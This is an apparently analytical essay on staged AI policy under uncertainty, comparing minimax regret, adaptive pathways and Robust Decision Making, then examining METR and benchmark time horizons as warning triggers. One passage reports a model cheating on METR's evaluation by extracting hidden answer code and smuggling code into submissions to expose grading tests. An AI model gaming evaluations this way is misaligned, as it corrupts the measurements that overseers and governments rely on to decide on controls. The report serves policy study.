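Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, recommends recalculating minimax regret in every period, as his school district did for each new cohort. Here the planner divides each year's patients between a standard treatment and a new drug. Let A be the average benefit of the standard treatment, which is known, and let L and U be the lowest and highest average benefits that the new drug might have. When A lies between L and U, the planner gives the new drug to this share of patients:

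(U − A) / (U − L)

This share makes the possible loss from using the drug too little equal to the possible loss from using it too much. The maximum regret is then (U − A)(A − L) / (U − L).

In Manski's invented case, the benefit is the number of years a patient survives out of the next five. Patients on the standard treatment survive 3.5 years on average. The new drug would give them 4.3, but at first the planner knows only that the figure lies between 0 and 5.

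| Year | Possible average survival on the new drug | Share given the new drug | Maximum regret, in years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% | 0 |

The share falls slightly after the first year, even though 10 percent of patients on the new drug have died, compared with 20 percent on the standard treatment. Those deaths rule out the most optimistic possibility, that everyone survives all five years, and the planner does not assume that a good first year predicts good later years.

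A planner who guarded against the worst outcome would give nobody the drug and would never learn that it was better. Manski notes that American regulators can make a similar mistake permanent, because a rejected drug is no longer used and so produces no more evidence. He suggests that they license the sale of a limited quantity for a limited time while longer trials continue, and recalculate the quantity as results come in.

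Recalculation causes no trouble here because each new group of patients can receive either treatment, regardless of earlier choices. But in the original AI example, early control is available only once, and it commits the government to controls in the second stage.

Spreading the treatment would also help after the warning, if harm from one AI developer could not reach anyone else. The government could control three sevenths of the industry and have a maximum regret of about 17 instead of 30. But Manski notes that in a small population, doing the best for the present group may conflict with learning enough to help later ones. This conflict could arise here because few developers build the most advanced AI.

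Manski also acknowledges that his rule may not minimise maximum regret over all periods taken together. The rule treats each group as well as current knowledge allows and requires no group to sacrifice for the others.

### A plan that needs no commitment

Manski's method leads to a different plan if the government can lift early controls without loss. The two stages are then separate decisions. In the first, controls have a regret of 10 if AI is benign, and going without them has a regret of 30 if AI is dangerous, so the government adopts controls. In the second, controls have a maximum regret of 40 and going without them has a maximum regret of 30, so the government lifts them. The resulting plan is to control AI now and lift the controls later, whatever the sign shows.

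| Plan | Dangerous, warning | Benign, false warning | Benign, no warning | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control now, never lift | 50 (0) | 50 (50) | 50 (50) | 50 |
| Control now, lift only if no warning appears | 50 (0) | 50 (50) | 10 (10) | 50 |
| Control now, lift later whatever is seen | 80 (30) | 10 (10) | 10 (10) | 30 |
| Wait, then control if the warning appears | 80 (30) | 40 (40) | 0 (0) | 40 |
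| Never control | 110 (60) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 60 |
| Benchmark | 50 | 0 | 0 | |

The plan's loss is 80 if AI is dangerous and 10 if it is benign. Its maximum regret is 30, compared with 40 for a committed government that waits. If the government recalculates after a warning, it still prefers to lift the controls, as planned. If there is no warning, lifting them is clearly right. Naive, sophisticated and committed governments would all choose this plan and carry it out.

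The plan remains best over a fairly wide range of costs, as long as early controls cost less than 35. Above that figure, the government would choose never to control AI, and it would keep to that choice too. The amount of second-stage harm also matters less than before. With the other figures unchanged, the plan is best if this harm is below 80. Above 80, waiting for a warning is best, and the government does impose controls when the warning comes.

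Other changes bring the reversal back. Suppose uncontrolled dangerous AI causes harm of 60 in the first stage and 85 in the second. The best plan at the start is again to control AI and lift the controls later whatever the sign shows, with a maximum regret of 45. After a warning, however, keeping the controls has a maximum regret of 40 and lifting them 45, so the government keeps them. Measured as it was at the start, its maximum regret is then 50 instead of 45. This illustrates Manski's warning that the best choice in each period may not be the best over all periods.

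The plan is most sensitive to the cost of lifting controls. If repeal costs r, lifting the controls after a warning has a maximum regret of 30 + r, and keeping them has a maximum regret of 40 − r. If r is above 5, the government therefore keeps the controls it planned to lift. If r is above 10, waiting for a warning is again the best plan at the start, and the government again needs some form of commitment to carry it out.

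The plan also does not use the sign, so the government must remove controls even just after a warning, which may be a mistake if the sign is informative. With the sign that never misses danger and gives a false alarm in a quarter of benign cases, lifting the controls only if no warning appears has an average regret of 0 if AI is dangerous and 20 if it is benign. Its maximum is therefore 20, which is better than 30. But if the government cannot carry the error rates forward, it will lift the controls even after a warning. To benefit from the better sign, it would again have to commit itself in advance.

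## How adaptive-pathways planning handles staged strategies

Planners who manage rivers and coasts also must decide what to build now and what to leave until later, often without agreed probabilities. Some use adaptive pathways, a method in which they map sequences of measures in advance and monitor the conditions for switching between them. They judge a measure mainly by whether it meets a fixed standard, rather than by how it compares with the best available option. The choice between these two criteria largely determines whether the reversal in the AI example can occur.

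### From objectives to a map of pathways

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) set out the method in ten steps in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. They illustrate it with the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that supplies much of the country with fresh water in dry periods, and warn that they simplify the case considerably.

Planners begin by defining success in measurable terms. In the Dutch case, success means no floods for the next 100 years, a water shortage no more than about once in ten years, and no damage to nature. They then ask where present policy would fall short. In the scenarios, the sea rises by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the population either falls from 16 million to 12 million or grows to 24 million.

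The third step is to list possible measures. The country could store more water in the lake, for example, or use less. For each measure, the planners then look for its adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the objectives. The date when those conditions arrive, which Haasnoot and colleagues call the measure's "sell-by date", depends on the scenario. A rough range is enough. For the IJsselmeer they estimated the dates from expert judgement and earlier model results, assuming that climate and society change at a steady rate. These are some of their estimates:

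| Measure | When it stops meeting the objectives | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let the lake's level vary more | 2030–2040 | None or minor |
| Raise the lake by 0.1 m with present infrastructure | 2050–2060 | None or minor |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | Low |
| Raise the lake by 0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 m in spring | After 2100 | Medium |
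| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Medium |

Next, the planners join the measures into pathways. When one measure reaches its tipping point, another replaces it. The pathways look like a metro map, with a line for each measure, stations where the planner can change lines, and a terminus where a measure fails. The planners leave out sequences that make no sense, such as raising the lake by 1.1 metres straight away, because that may prove unnecessary and the government can still do it later.

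Every pathway on the finished map meets the minimum standard, so planners use costs and side effects only to choose among them. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest choosing two to four preferred pathways that reflect different outlooks. In their example, people who trust government to control water would manage the lake's level, people who put the environment first would adapt farming to the water available, and people who favour markets would rely on new technology. All three groups could accept more efficient water use as the first step.

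People using a pathways map can agree on the first step and resolve their disagreement about the next one later, whereas Savage's jury had to settle on a single option.

### Preparation, triggers and monitoring

In the seventh step, planners prepare for things to go differently than expected. To keep the option of a higher lake level, the government can restrict building outside the dikes now. When sluices wear out, it can replace them with ones that would work at other water levels. If it does raise the water level, it can build shallow zones and islands to replace lost habitat.

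The planners also choose warning signs and triggers. A trigger is the point at which they begin the next measure. It has to come early enough for the work to be finished before the tipping point, where the current measure fails. If raising the dikes takes ten years, the trigger has to come at least ten years before the tipping point.

The eighth step is to combine all this into a plan for what to do now, what to do now to keep later options open, and what can wait. The water level in the IJsselmeer may eventually need to rise by as much as 1.5 metres, but not before about 2080. The government can start with flexible water levels and more efficient water use, and pay for research into hardier crops. The last two steps are to carry out these first measures and to monitor the signs, leaving all other measures until a trigger is reached.

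Preparation can also make a government more likely to take the later step. In the AI example, suppose spending 5 on inspectors and draft laws in the first stage cuts the cost of second-stage controls from 40 to 25. Waiting and acting on the warning would then cost 70 if AI is dangerous, 30 after a false warning and 5 if no warning appears. The regrets are 20, 30 and 5, so the maximum regret falls from 40 to 30.

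The reversal also disappears. After the warning, the maximum regret is 25 for controlling AI and 45 for doing nothing, so the government imposes the controls even if it repeats the calculation with only the remaining options. With second-stage harm of 70, it does so whenever late controls cost less than 35. Preparation can therefore lower the cost of late controls enough that the government still chooses them, even though it can no longer control AI early.

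### How Robust Decision Making uses regret

In Robust Decision Making, a method developed at RAND, analysts start with a proposed strategy and look for ways it could fail. They simulate the strategy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, then use a statistical search called scenario discovery to find what the failures have in common, such as low rainfall combined with fast population growth. They change the strategy to deal with that weakness and test it again.

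To compare strategies, planners test each one in every future and calculate its regret there. Sometimes they then apply minimax regret, but more often they use a version of the domain criterion, which favours the strategy that does well enough in the largest number of futures. "Well enough" may mean that either the cost or the regret stays below a limit. This rule gives less weight to the single worst case than minimax regret does.

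In an early application, Robalino and Lempert compared four policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-carbon technology, both together, and neither. They simulated 1,611 futures and measured each policy's regret in lost world economic output. The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two. The tax alone was best in futures where new technology spread easily and climate damage was small, and the combination was best in the rest.

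Both instruments were staged. The tax would rise by a fixed percentage each year. The subsidy would end for good once the technology had won a set share of the market, or if it had failed to reach a minimum share after a set number of years. The simulation applied these rules automatically over decades of simulated time, and the analysts calculated regret from the results. This is the regret of a committed planner, so in the AI example it would be the committed government's 40, not the naive government's 60.

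Robalino and Lempert's rules allowed for some political resistance. The tax could not rise faster than the estimated damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, and it fell back to its starting level in a recession. By building expected departures into the rules, the analysts did part of what a sophisticated planner does. They did not examine how a legislature could make sure that its successors followed the strategy. Isley and colleagues later used Robust Decision Making to explore the politics of that problem.

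The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states handled later steps in the same way in a study of the Colorado River. They tested packages of water projects in 23,508 futures. A simulated manager checked the levels of two large reservoirs and the river's flow over the previous five years, and started the next project on the list when these fell below set levels. In follow-up work, Evan Bloom used Bayes' rule to model how managers' expectations might change as evidence came in, and used the results to design the strategy. He included learning in the plan from the start, but still assumed that managers would later do what the plan prescribes.

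### The two methods on the same river

*Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) applies both methods to the Waas, an imaginary stretch of river based on a Dutch branch of the Rhine. Each simulation covers 100 years and adds up flood damage, deaths and the cost of the measures. The simulations vary the climate, land use, dike strength and the damage caused by a given depth of water. The planner can choose from 20 measures, including higher dikes, more room for the river, floating houses and earlier evacuation.

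The Robust Decision Making analysis began with 5,000 simulations in which the planner does nothing. In 972 of these, flood damage exceeded 50 billion euros. Of those 972, 91 percent combined severe climate change with growing towns, and damage exceeded the same threshold in 90 percent of all simulations with that combination.

They then tested five measures. The two most promising were giving the river more room and building dikes half a metre higher than needed for a flood with a 1-in-500 chance each year. To find the weaknesses that remained, they lowered the limit on damage to 10 billion euros. The failures were now harder to explain, and the two best descriptions together covered only 64 percent of them.

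In the third round they tested combinations and stronger dikes. For the three best policies, they counted a simulation as a failure if more than 300 people died, which happened in 3,773 of 15,000 simulations. Although the policies had improved, the failure rate was higher than in the first round, about 25 percent compared with 19, only because the definition of failure had changed.

Finally, Kwakkel and colleagues made the policy adaptive. The planner builds dikes to the 1-in-500 standard and raises them to a 1-in-1,000 standard only if the river's flow strongly suggests severe climate change. They tested this policy with and without widening the dikes, and both versions further reduced costs, damage and deaths.

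One adaptive-pathways study of river flooding used a search program to assemble sequences of measures. The planner moves to the next measure if a flood of a specified severity has occurred in the past five years. The program searched for sequences with a low average and a small spread of costs, damage and deaths, and it found 11 that offered different trade-offs. As a first measure, a small or medium scheme to give the river more room would be enough for only a few years. Dikes built to the 1-in-500 standard plus half a metre would be enough for 50 to 75 years, after which the planner could raise them further or build floating houses.

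The search needed 200,000 simulations to examine 1,000 pathways, while Robust Decision Making used 70,000 to examine 14 policies. Only one policy, raising the dikes to the 1-in-1,000 standard, appeared in both analyses. Yet when Kwakkel and colleagues judged the final adaptive policy by the measures they had used for the pathways, none of the 11 pathways beat it on all six.

They conclude that the methods complement each other. Robust Decision Making shows which conditions cause a plan to fail, and therefore what to monitor, but its result depends on which plan the analysts choose to improve in each round. The search covers far more plans, but someone has to specify the measures and triggers in advance.

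Neither analysis calculates regret. Both simulate a planner who starts the next measure as soon as the trigger arrives, so both assume commitment.

### Fixed and adaptive plans for a Californian water agency

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency treats wastewater and sells imported water in southern California. It serves about 875,000 people across 242 square miles of western San Bernardino County, according to its *Climate Change Action Plan* (2019). In 2005, the agency adopted a fixed 25-year plan to meet expected demand. RAND noted that, at about that time, few Californian water agencies had formally included climate change in their plans.

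In *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change* (2010), Lempert and Groves tested the agency's plan with Robust Decision Making. MEDIATION's *Robust Decision Making*, a policy brief on methods for adapting to climate change, describes the test. The futures varied in six respects:

- temperature and rainfall
- demand for water
- the effect of climate change on imported water
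- how much rain reaches the groundwater as towns grow and rainfall changes
- how far the agency achieves its goals for recycling and replenishing groundwater
- the future cost of imports and of greater efficiency

Lempert and Groves compared four fixed and four adaptive strategies, and measured the costs of supplying water and of shortages. Under an adaptive strategy, the simulated agency compared projected supply and demand every five years and took further measures if the gap was too large. The original plan became very expensive if rainfall fell sharply, if imports fell more than expected, or if less rain reached the groundwater.

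In each case examined, the adaptive version of a strategy failed in fewer futures than the fixed version. One promising strategy was to expand groundwater storage and recycling early, monitor supply and demand, and invest in efficiency and stormwater capture if shortages were projected. It eliminated more than 80 percent of the high-cost outcomes found at the start. That figure does not isolate the benefit of adapting, because the strategy also does more at the beginning than the original plan.

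This study partly relaxes the assumption of perfect obedience by letting the agency fall short of its own goals for recycling and groundwater. But the simulated agency still carries out the review every five years and acts on the result. Someone planning AI policy could also treat a failure to act as a scenario. That scenario would raise the staged plan's maximum regret to 60, as a missed warning would, so under minimax regret the government should control AI now.

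### Why a fixed limit can prevent the reversal

Suppose the government in the AI example will not accept harm above 50 in any one stage. Uncontrolled dangerous AI causes harm of 40 in the first stage and 70 in the second. In adaptive-pathways terms, a policy of no controls reaches its tipping point at the end of the first stage if AI is dangerous, and never reaches it if AI is benign.

The government can therefore wait. Once the warning appears, it has to impose controls, because AI may be dangerous and, without controls, would then cause harm of 70. The limit is still 50, even though "control now" is no longer available.

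This is true of fixed limits in general. Whether a plan meets a fixed limit depends only on that plan's own results, so losing some other option cannot make the plan unacceptable. A plan that meets the limit in every scenario at the start also meets it in whichever scenarios remain after a sign appears.

A limit on harm prevents the government from reversing its plan only if the limit rules out leaving AI uncontrolled. If the limit were 80, leaving AI uncontrolled would also be acceptable, and the government would need another way to choose between the acceptable plans. If it used minimax regret, it would again plan to act on the warning and then refuse to.

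A limit on harm also doesn't account for the cost of complying. With the limit at 50, the government would impose controls after a warning even if they cost 400 instead of 40. It could add a limit of 100 on the cost of controls, but then neither imposing controls nor going without them would be acceptable. And if danger can arrive without a warning, the staged plan breaks the limit on harm, so the government would have to control AI either from the beginning or in the second stage whatever the sign showed.

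Analysts using Robust Decision Making often count the futures in which a strategy succeeds, which avoids some of this rigidity. Whether it also avoids the reversal depends on what they count as success. Suppose they simulate ten futures. In five, AI is dangerous and the warning appears. In the other five, AI is benign, but the warning still appears in two. The table shows how many futures count as successes under a limit on total cost and under a limit on regret. After the warning, the analysts calculate regret using only the remaining options.

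| Choice | Futures with cost of 100 or less | Futures with regret of 35 or less |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, out of 10: control now | 10 | 5 |
| At the start, out of 10: never control | 5 | 5 |
| At the start, out of 10: wait, then control if the warning appears | 10 | 8 |
| After the warning, out of 7: control | 7 | 5 |
| After the warning, out of 7: leave uncontrolled | 2 | 7 |

With the limit on cost, waiting is one of the two best plans at the start, and the government still wants to impose controls after the warning. With the limit on regret, waiting is clearly the best plan at the start, but after the warning the government prefers to do nothing. This is because "control now" is no longer available, which reduces the regret of inaction in the five dangerous futures from 60 to 30, below the limit.

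Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds under a fixed cost limit is dynamically consistent, because the total is the sum of the successes in futures with the warning and in futures without it. If a different step after the warning succeeded in more of the remaining futures, a plan containing that step would have had a higher total at the start. Choosing the plan with the highest count is equivalent to giving every simulated future the same probability and maximising the chance of success. The method therefore uses probabilities implicitly, and its result depends on how many futures of each kind the analysts choose to simulate.

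The search that Kwakkel and colleagues used for their pathways raises a different problem, because it measures the spread of results across all futures as well as the average. Suppose a sign appears in half of all futures. One plan costs 60 in every future. Another costs 60 without the sign and 40 with it, so its average cost is 50 and its spread, measured by standard deviation, is 10. A planner who would accept an average cost 2 higher to reduce the standard deviation by 1 prefers the first plan. But if the sign appears, the first plan costs 60 and the second costs 40, so the planner switches to the second. The planner switches even though no option has disappeared, because the spread at the start depended partly on futures that the sign has now ruled out.

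### When planners reconsider the limit

Adaptive plans are designed to be revised. Haasnoot and colleagues took much of the monitoring in their method from an earlier approach, Adaptive Policymaking, in which planners should reassess the whole plan when its main assumptions are clearly no longer valid. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, likewise use signals to show when planners should take a later step "or revisit decisions".

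A reassessment need not cause a reversal. If planners learn that the sea is rising faster than they thought but keep the same safety standard, they may, with good reason, change the measures or their timing. The inconsistency returns if they adjust the standard to suit the remaining options.

Suppose the government sets a limit of 60 on total cost. At the start, the only option that meets this limit in every scenario is to control AI immediately. Suppose a delay in parliament then uses up the first stage. If AI is dangerous, no remaining option can meet the limit, because late controls bring the total to 80 and doing nothing brings it to 110. If the government responds by raising the limit to 110, it makes inaction acceptable. A limit on regret, such as "no more than 20 above the best we can still achieve", would rise automatically.

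Standards change in practice, and the choice of standard has large effects. Haasnoot and colleagues first estimated that present policy for the IJsselmeer would be enough for about 30 years. They had intended to allow a shortage once in ten years, but newer model results suggested that their pathways met a stricter standard of one shortage in 100 years. Under the intended standard, present policy might last about 50 years. They also observe that policymakers sometimes keep targets vague, which makes it hard to determine when a measure has failed.

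Some changes of standard are legitimate. Haasnoot and colleagues include society's values among the things to monitor, such as how much risk of flood or drought people accept. A government that raises its limit because voters now accept more risk is responding to new information about what they want. But an outsider may struggle to tell whether a government raised its limit for this reason or because it missed the chance to do better.

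Neither Haasnoot and colleagues nor Kwakkel and colleagues discuss dynamic consistency in the decision theorists' sense. Haasnoot and colleagues come closest when they describe the method's strengths. Planners prepare for change, so they do not have to improvise each time, and they use monitoring and corrections to keep working toward the original goals. This assumes that later planners will still hold those goals. The fixed standard removes one reason for abandoning a staged plan, but a later government can still decide that the standard was too strict.

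### Choosing signs that are early and reliable

Monitoring the danger itself is often impractical. A trend in the Rhine's highest flows would be the most direct sign of growing flood risk, but Haasnoot and colleagues explain that it is very difficult to detect because the peaks vary so much from year to year and the records are so short. Sea level, population and land use change gradually and are easier to follow. For water demand, Haasnoot and colleagues suggest monitoring the area of farmland and the crops grown on it.

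In their adaptive policy for the Waas, Kwakkel and colleagues use low water in the river as an indirect sign of when to build higher dikes. They do so because earlier work on the Rhine had found that one of the best indicators of climate change was the number of days a year on which the flow falls below 1,200 cubic metres per second, averaged over 30 years. Using low water this way works as long as the same change in climate causes both the low flows and the floods.

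One unusual year hardly affects a long average, which makes it reliable but also slow to respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the number of low-flow days suddenly rises from 10 a year to 40 and stays there. The 30-year average rises by only one day each year. If the trigger is 25 days, the average reaches it 15 years after the change, and construction begins only then. A ten-year average would reach the trigger in five years, but a few dry summers could also push it there by chance.

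The triggers in the pathways analysis respond quickly, since a single flood is enough to activate them. But they respond to damage that has already happened, and a severe flood can occur by chance even if the climate has not changed. Kwakkel and colleagues call these triggers reactive and the low-flow sign more proactive, and suggest including it in future searches for pathways.

They also follow a rule of thumb from Hamarat and colleagues about what to monitor. If an uncertain factor contributes to every way the plan can fail, the planner should deal with it now. Warning signs are more useful for factors that cause only some of the failures. In the AI example, never controlling AI can lead to large losses only if AI is dangerous, so the rule would favour early action. But the rule ignores the losses from acting unnecessarily, which are the only reason to wait in that example.

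### Adoption and follow-through

Public bodies in several countries have taken up adaptive planning. The project that prepared London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan used decision trees to work out a sequence of responses to rising seas. By 2013, planners were also developing adaptive plans for New York and New Zealand. In the Netherlands, a commission appointed in 2007 led to a Delta Act and a Delta Programme, whose chair said it aimed to keep options open and avoid lock-in. The programme's guide for planners includes the IJsselmeer example. The Bureau of Reclamation tried Robust Decision Making in a pilot study before using it for the Colorado River.

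Sometimes an agency adopts only part of the method. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a plan for monitoring conditions that affect investments the district had already chosen. It did not formally develop alternative strategies for comparison.

Adopting a plan does not show that an agency will act when a trigger arrives. Haasnoot and colleagues and Kwakkel and colleagues test their plans in simplified or imaginary cases, and neither group reports a real trigger that officials obeyed or ignored. Such evidence is slow to appear because the timescales are long. On the original estimates for the IJsselmeer, present policy would last until the 2040s, and the largest measures would not be due until late in the century. Even if officials obeyed a trigger, that would be little evidence of whether the plan was good. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier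 RAND study, which pointed out that following a single plan over time cannot prove a planning method works without a competing plan to compare it with.

Dutch dikes come closest to having a trigger that officials follow routinely. The law sets a safety standard for each protected area, such as a critical water level that may occur only once in 1,250 years. Kwakkel and colleagues say the standard procedure is to update the flood that a dike must withstand as new measurements come in, and to raise the dike accordingly. Raising a dike is familiar work under an existing legal duty, while moving farms or changing their crops would require a new political decision and affect different people.

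Haasnoot and colleagues expect politics to influence when planners can take the larger steps. They advise having the plans ready for a favourable moment, such as a dry year, when public support is likely to be higher, or the replacement of an old sluice, when the extra work can be done at the same time. Another advantage they see is that the map shows how long a decision can wait if political conditions are unsuitable. This helps a planner who needs time, but a reluctant government can also use it to work out how long it can put the decision off.

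## Whether AI warning signs arrive in time

The sea rises slowly enough that a planner can start raising a dike ten years before the extra height is needed. AI may leave much less time to respond, since by some measures the abilities of the best models have doubled several times within a year. A staged AI policy therefore needs a warning sign that is measurable, hard for interested parties to dispute, and early enough for the controls to take effect.

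### How early the trigger has to be

The best-known candidate for a warning sign is the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has the AI model being tested attempt each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, and the model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

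Suppose that the horizon doubles every d months, and that L months pass between the trigger and the moment when controls take effect. Over those L months the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). If the government wants controls in force by the time the horizon reaches a level D, it must set the trigger at:

D / 2^(L/d)

In this example, a response needs 12 months and D is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The 160 hours is illustrative because nobody has established where danger begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported doubling times of 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. The middle row of the table uses a round four months.

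| Doubling time | Growth during a 12-month response | Trigger for readiness at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 44 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 20 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 9 hours |

The top and bottom rows come from the same series of measurements and differ only in the year from which METR starts the trend line. The notice a government gets from the trigger is proportional to the doubling time, so if the real doubling time is half the one it planned for, it gets half the notice. With the trigger at 44 hours and an actual doubling time of 89 days, a government that needs 12 months would have about five and a half months.

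In the AI example, the warning appears at the end of the first stage and controls work immediately. Suppose instead that a share f of the second stage passes before controls take effect, and that harm and the cost of controls both build up evenly. If AI is dangerous, the staged plan then costs 40 + 70f + 40(1 − f), or 80 + 30f. Its regret is 30 + 30f, the same as for a warning sign that misses a share f of dangerous cases. Controlling now has a regret of 50, so waiting is still better if the delay takes up less than two thirds of the second stage. This assumes that late controls still work. If AI systems could evade them by then, the warning would come too late to help.

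### Where the measurements run out

In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Two of the three triggers in the table, at 20 and 44 hours, are above that limit. A model had apparently already passed the third, at 9 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A government choosing from these triggers that May would have had to pick one that METR could not measure reliably or one that a model had probably already passed.

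If the trigger is set at 16 hours, the highest value METR trusted, the horizon has to double about 3.3 times to reach 160 hours. That would take about 21 months at the slowest of the three rates, 13 at the middle one and less than 10 at the fastest.

Even below the limit, measurements are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling, which is longer than the response itself. The imprecision is partly due to a shortage of hard tasks. The January version had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

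Replacing the tasks can also change the measured horizon of the same model. When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. If a law had set a trigger at three hours, this revision would have moved GPT-5 from below it to above it. The two GPT-5 estimates lie within each other's margin of error, but a trigger set at a single number does not account for that margin, and a developer facing expensive controls would have good reason to argue for the old tasks.

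METR changed the tasks again in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work called for judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Longer tasks should help with the 16-hour limit. But the update's full title is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and that difficulty may make it hard to write a trigger years ahead.

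The formula also assumes that every doubling takes the same time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's fastest trend, with a doubling time of 89 days, comes from the period when the best models passed through this easy range, so it may exaggerate how quickly the horizon will double from here. If so, a government that relied on it would set the trigger too low and act too soon.

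### When the score depends on the test

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests used to mark them. METR calculated the horizon in three ways, and the table compares the results with the three triggers.

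| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Trigger at 9 hours | Trigger at 20 hours | Trigger at 44 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 | Met | Met | Met |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – | Met | Met | Met |

The lowest and highest readings are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is more than 18 months of progress if each doubling takes four months. METR did not consider any of the three readings robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That approach is sensible, but an agency that has to impose controls at a stated number cannot easily rely on a general impression instead.

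The plan could say in advance that METR's standard method applies, which counts cheating as failure. That would settle the argument over GPT-5.6 Sol by setting its figure at 11.3 hours. But a government worried about AI systems that break into computers would also want to know how well a model finds and exploits flaws in a test, and the standard method gives no credit for that skill.

A similar dispute arose over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes information to it and determines what it retains between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on the same day. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, which also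 preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The run with the second harness also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

A trigger at 80 percent would have been met that day in the second harness but not in the standard one. The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the second harness with reasoning switched off. It also reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. With both models in the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain.

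OpenAI had objected to the standard harness before Astra appeared. In July 2026, it argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better if it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI wanted the higher score in this case, but if that score triggered controls on its products, it would have an equally respectable technical argument for the lower one.

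Naming the harness in the plan would prevent this argument and make scores comparable over time, but it would not make them a good guide to danger. Anyone who wants to misuse a model will pick the set-up that works best, so a cautious government would base its trigger on the highest score from any available harness. It would then have to accept that new software can set off the trigger without any new model.

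### When the trend changes after the plan is written

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on a separate set of cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, and that it was unclear whether this marked a new, faster trend. The February estimate uses the horizon at which models succeed 80 percent of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

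A government that had used the November figure to set a trigger 12 months ahead of some dangerous level would have had only seven months if the February figure was right, and less if the two newer models marked a faster trend. It had three months to discover the error. A fixed trigger therefore needs a rule for moving it when the doubling time changes, but every revision is an opportunity for lobbying, and models may already have passed a lower trigger.

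The public trend may also lag behind what companies have built. METR publishes a time horizon only after the model is public, skips some models, and needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation. In November 2026 it released the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Much of the evidence came from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

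The 1.9 applies to the index and does not carry over directly to time horizons. But if a time horizon that had been doubling every four months began doubling every two months, it would grow 64-fold during a 12-month response. To finish by the time the horizon reached 160 hours, the response would have to start when it was 2.5 hours, a level GPT-5 passed in August 2025.

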